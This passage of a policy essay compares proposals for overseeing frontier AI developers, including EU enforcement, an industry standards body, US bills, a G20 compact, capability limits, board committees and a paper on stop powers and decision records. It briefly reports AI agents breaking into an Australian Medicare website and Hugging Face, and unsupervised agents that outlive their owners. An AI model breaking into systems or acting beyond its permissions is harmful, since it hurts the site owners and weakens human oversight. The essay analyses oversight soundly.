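These roles are similar to the four layers in the White House accord, but the code is a way to comply with a law, the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order it off the European market and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, that is almost $2 billion. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is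 too early to know how readily it will use them against an American company. Neither Altman nor Amodei would have to pay a fine personally, because the Commission would impose it on the company.

### A safety body run by the industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly proposed the idea on 14 July 2026 as a standards body led by the United States, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

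The companies first wanted the government to take part (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House drafted an executive order for a joint body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays this account from anonymous sources.

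OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on an AI standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch yet, and it is unclear how the body would fit with the White House accord.

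The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into working standards, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this, but some of the planners think it has too few resources.

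Common rules for reporting incidents would be useful. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents that it published with its own reporting rules. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the case, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly depends on injury, death or catastrophic risk.

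Görgen objects that companies which concealed their own incidents would write the rules for everyone. The choice of people raises a related worry about capture. 李 reports that the planners discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible scientific advisers. Some of the possible advisers had not been approached, so it is possible that neither is involved. Both are well qualified, but Barnes would help set the standards for auditors while running an organisation that does similar work, and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI. Few people are experts in this field, and most have ties to the companies.

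The planners don't expect Meta or most developers of open models to face evaluation at first, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that three leading companies would then be setting the terms on which their competitors may enter the market.

Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI body would have no such oversight. FINRA can also fine individual brokers and bar them from the industry, but the AI body is not reported to have similar power over executives. A company that disliked a decision could presumably leave the body.

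### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Congress could provide the missing oversight. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
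- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a company needs approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind it. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

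Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to set stricter rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original bill in July with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

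None of the three is law, and Congress is very unlikely to pass proposals this new before its session ends in early January. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, longer than the 13 months OpenAI took to get from GPT-5 to Astra, the first model it rated "Critical".

Liability might change companies' behaviour without requiring a regulator to understand every model. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California law against hacking, according to Duball. Victims may not need a new law if the court accepts that this law applies, but the SAFE AI Act would close an important gap if the court decides that nobody at OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did by themselves.

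Critics of licensing worry that a hospital or a security team might wait months for a model that turns out to be safe, and that attackers could use the time to find weaknesses the model would have caught. Congress could shorten the wait with a deadline for the regulator and a short list of tests published in advance. But if a model counted as approved whenever the deadline passed, an understaffed regulator would approve models it hadn't finished checking.

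A licensing office would also be a new centre of power, and its head would probably answer to the president. In 2026 the president threatened companies for slowing down, and his administration tried to punish Anthropic across its whole business. An official who can block an unsafe model can also delay a safe one from a company that has displeased the White House. Companies already face some of this risk, since Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. A statute would at least give companies written criteria to cite in court.

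### An agreement between countries and a limit between companies

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles first.

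The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly every frontier company. But it decides by consensus and has no inspectors or courts, so any penalties would have to come from national law. If Britain waits for the compact before it legislates, other countries may do the same.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

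One proposal is to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower numbers generally mean a more capable model. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that outsiders could recalculate if they had the model and the test text.

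Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. After pretraining, companies improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for completing tasks, so one model could be much better at hacking than another with the same perplexity. A limit on perplexity might therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

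The harder issue is who would decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. Companies judging one another would have a commercial reason to hold their competitors back, and they might also trade approvals. An outside judge would need some way to enforce its decision, which would again require contracts or legislation.

### Safety experts on the board, and the public outside it

Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, modeled on the audit, compensation and nominating committees at listed companies. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend safety rules to the board, arrange regular audits and hold management to the rules.

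Anthropic could benefit from AI expertise on its board's safety and risk committee, which had no AI specialist in October. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee but, as far as its published terms show, doesn't require the committee's members to know anything about AI.

Fan and Nguyen's committee would still only make recommendations, which the other directors could ignore at a company whose chief executive controls the board. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association keep a public list of possible members. This might help startups find experts, but an association of investors has an interest in candidates who won't cost investors much. And since companies can choose where to incorporate, a state with strict rules might lose them to another.

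None of these arrangements gives ordinary people a direct say in decisions. Austin thinks that oversight must be representative, transparent and accountable from the start, because these qualities will be harder to add once companies and officials have settled into their roles. The planned industry body fails on all three counts, because three companies would choose its leaders, they have been designing it in private, and voters could not remove anyone. A federal regulator would do better, since it would answer to elected politicians.

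A legislature could put members of the public on a regulator's board, or require the regulator to publish draft decisions and respond to objections. These measures suit slower questions, such as what level of risk the regulator should accept, but would not work well for an urgent decision about one model.

### Who can say no?

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, starts from a smaller demand. It asks companies to answer three questions in public:

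1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable when a decision goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what can they do about one they think is wrong?
3. What happens if AI systems build their successors too quickly for people to review them?

Rosenbacke and colleagues set four requirements for companies' answers, because companies could easily respond with reassuring generalities. An answer must include the name of the person responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number that someone else can measure. It must also identify a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer. A company that has done neither may say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish anything less as a non-answer.

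They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because a high number could reflect either vigilant supervisors or careless engineers. They think the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is more informative.

The paper then proposes three measures that would produce good answers.

**Every important decision would have a name attached.** Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone can still stop or undo it. Later it would add what happened. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, while the challengers' names would stay confidential. The record would also have to cover decisions made long before a release. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring of models during tests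 and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Görgen adds that the employees identified Brockman as responsible for day-to-day security decisions. With a proper record, outsiders could learn whether anyone had answered those warnings, and who, without needing a leak.

The same measure covers AI agents that keep running after the person who started them has moved on. Each would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date.

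One proposal would place a supervisory team inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and money from a fund that all the companies pay into. The team could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Concerns would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The embedded evaluators now at Anthropic have the access but not the power to stop anything.

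Under one proposal, companies would publish two clocks for each new model. One would measure the time from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The other would measure how long an independent team took to complete a review that the team had defined beforehand. If a company finishes a model every six months and its only review team takes eight months over each, the first review ends eight months after its model is ready, the second ten months after, and the third twelve months after. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". Each company would also publish, in advance, a rule about what the reviewers must finish before it takes the next step.

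Both time measurements would show whether checking was falling behind, but they wouldn't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. In the OpenAI incident, about two months passed between the first signs of trouble and the audit that showed how significant they were.

### From publication to contract to law

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose introducing these measures in three steps. First, a company can publish its decision records, its two clocks and a map of who holds which powers, which it can start doing on its own as early as next week. Second, a contract would establish the supervisor's power to stop things, because somebody outside the company has to hold it. The contract would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so no company would have to bind itself alone. The third step is law, because a company facing a very expensive stop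 could withdraw from a contract or move its work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think lasting oversight needs licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

Banking followed roughly this path. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house and could expel a member that failed. Legislators later took over the job. The paper collects fifty older examples, from football referees to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line, and finds that nearly all began as a single rule. It calls these examples illustrations rather than evidence. They are mostly rules that survived, and many more might have started small and led nowhere.

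Publication is also riskier for a company than the paper suggests. A record naming the executive who overrode a warning would be very useful to anyone suing the company, as people are now suing OpenAI. Lawyers might advise executives to avoid written warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by whether it was reasonable at the time, regardless of what happened later, but a court doesn't have to do the same.

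The paper predicts that openness will help AI companies win business, because hospitals and banks could deploy AI faster if they could show who had checked it. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026 without any such records, so most customers evidently weren't waiting for them. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they might benefit if companies adopted the idea.

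The paper deals better with the danger that a supervisor could be captured or become too powerful. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. Companies could appeal quickly. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, because it can fail by doing nothing. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before it collapsed in 2023.

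A separate body would judge the companies' public answers. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its funding, and it would dissolve if no company or investment fund took part within two years. The proposal acknowledges that the body would itself need oversight.

The table puts the five questions to each arrangement. "Open" means that nobody has announced an answer.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the overseer | What the overseer may see | Power to stop a decision | Penalty for defiance | Reaches named leaders |
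|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | Reports on the company's controls | Only the company's own board | None announced | No |
| SB 53 | California's voters, who elect the attorney general | Published frameworks and incident reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| EU code and AI Act | European Commission | Documents and models | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Assigns roles, but fines the company |
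| Industry safety body | The founding companies | Open | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Three bills in Congress | Federal government | Models under evaluation, and company premises under the SAFE AI Act | Yes | A blocked model, plus liability under the SAFE AI Act | Duties fall mainly on companies |
| Manchester Compact | Open | Disclosed risks and incidents | Open | Open | Open |
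| OpenAI's capability limits | Open | A shared measure of capability | Yes in principle, but by whom is open | Open | Open |
| Board safety committee | Whoever chooses the company's directors | Inside information and expert advice | No, it advises the board | None specified | Gives three directors a specific duty |
| Supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* | An independent body | Whatever an employee can see | Yes, for listed actions | Breach of contract, and later legal sanctions | Yes, through decision records |

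### Two releases put to the four-part test

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Both were major releases, and each company had published a good deal about its model's risks. The table shows how much the public knows about the decisions to release the two models.

| | Anthropic's release of Fable 5 | OpenAI's release of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Not public | Not public. The Safety and Security Committee has the final say, but how its members voted is unknown |
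| Date | Released on 9 June. The date of the decision is not public | Released in September. The date of the committee's review is not public |
| Number | The hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, by Anthropic's estimate. The number of internal challenges is not public | The number of internal challenges is not public |
| Stop used or tested | Anthropic says it held back Mythos, a related model, for four months. No independent test is public | OpenAI paused some of Astra's training. The committee's chair says it twice requested delays to earlier models. No independent test is public |

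Neither release would meet this standard, mainly because nobody outside the companies can name the person who made the decision. It may not have been Amodei or Altman, since a chief executive can approve a release without having seen the warnings, and a committee can approve one without a vote. Neither company has been asked to meet the standard, and each might have much of the information in its files.

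Publishing the missing names and dates would take a page and give competitors almost nothing useful. The number of challenges is more sensitive, because a newspaper could turn "eleven objections" into a scandal even if the company had dealt with all of them. If a company published the number for every model, readers could compare them.

In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreigners' access to Fable led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. This shows that a government can stop a model quickly without a new law, but no independent safety reviewer had asked for the order.
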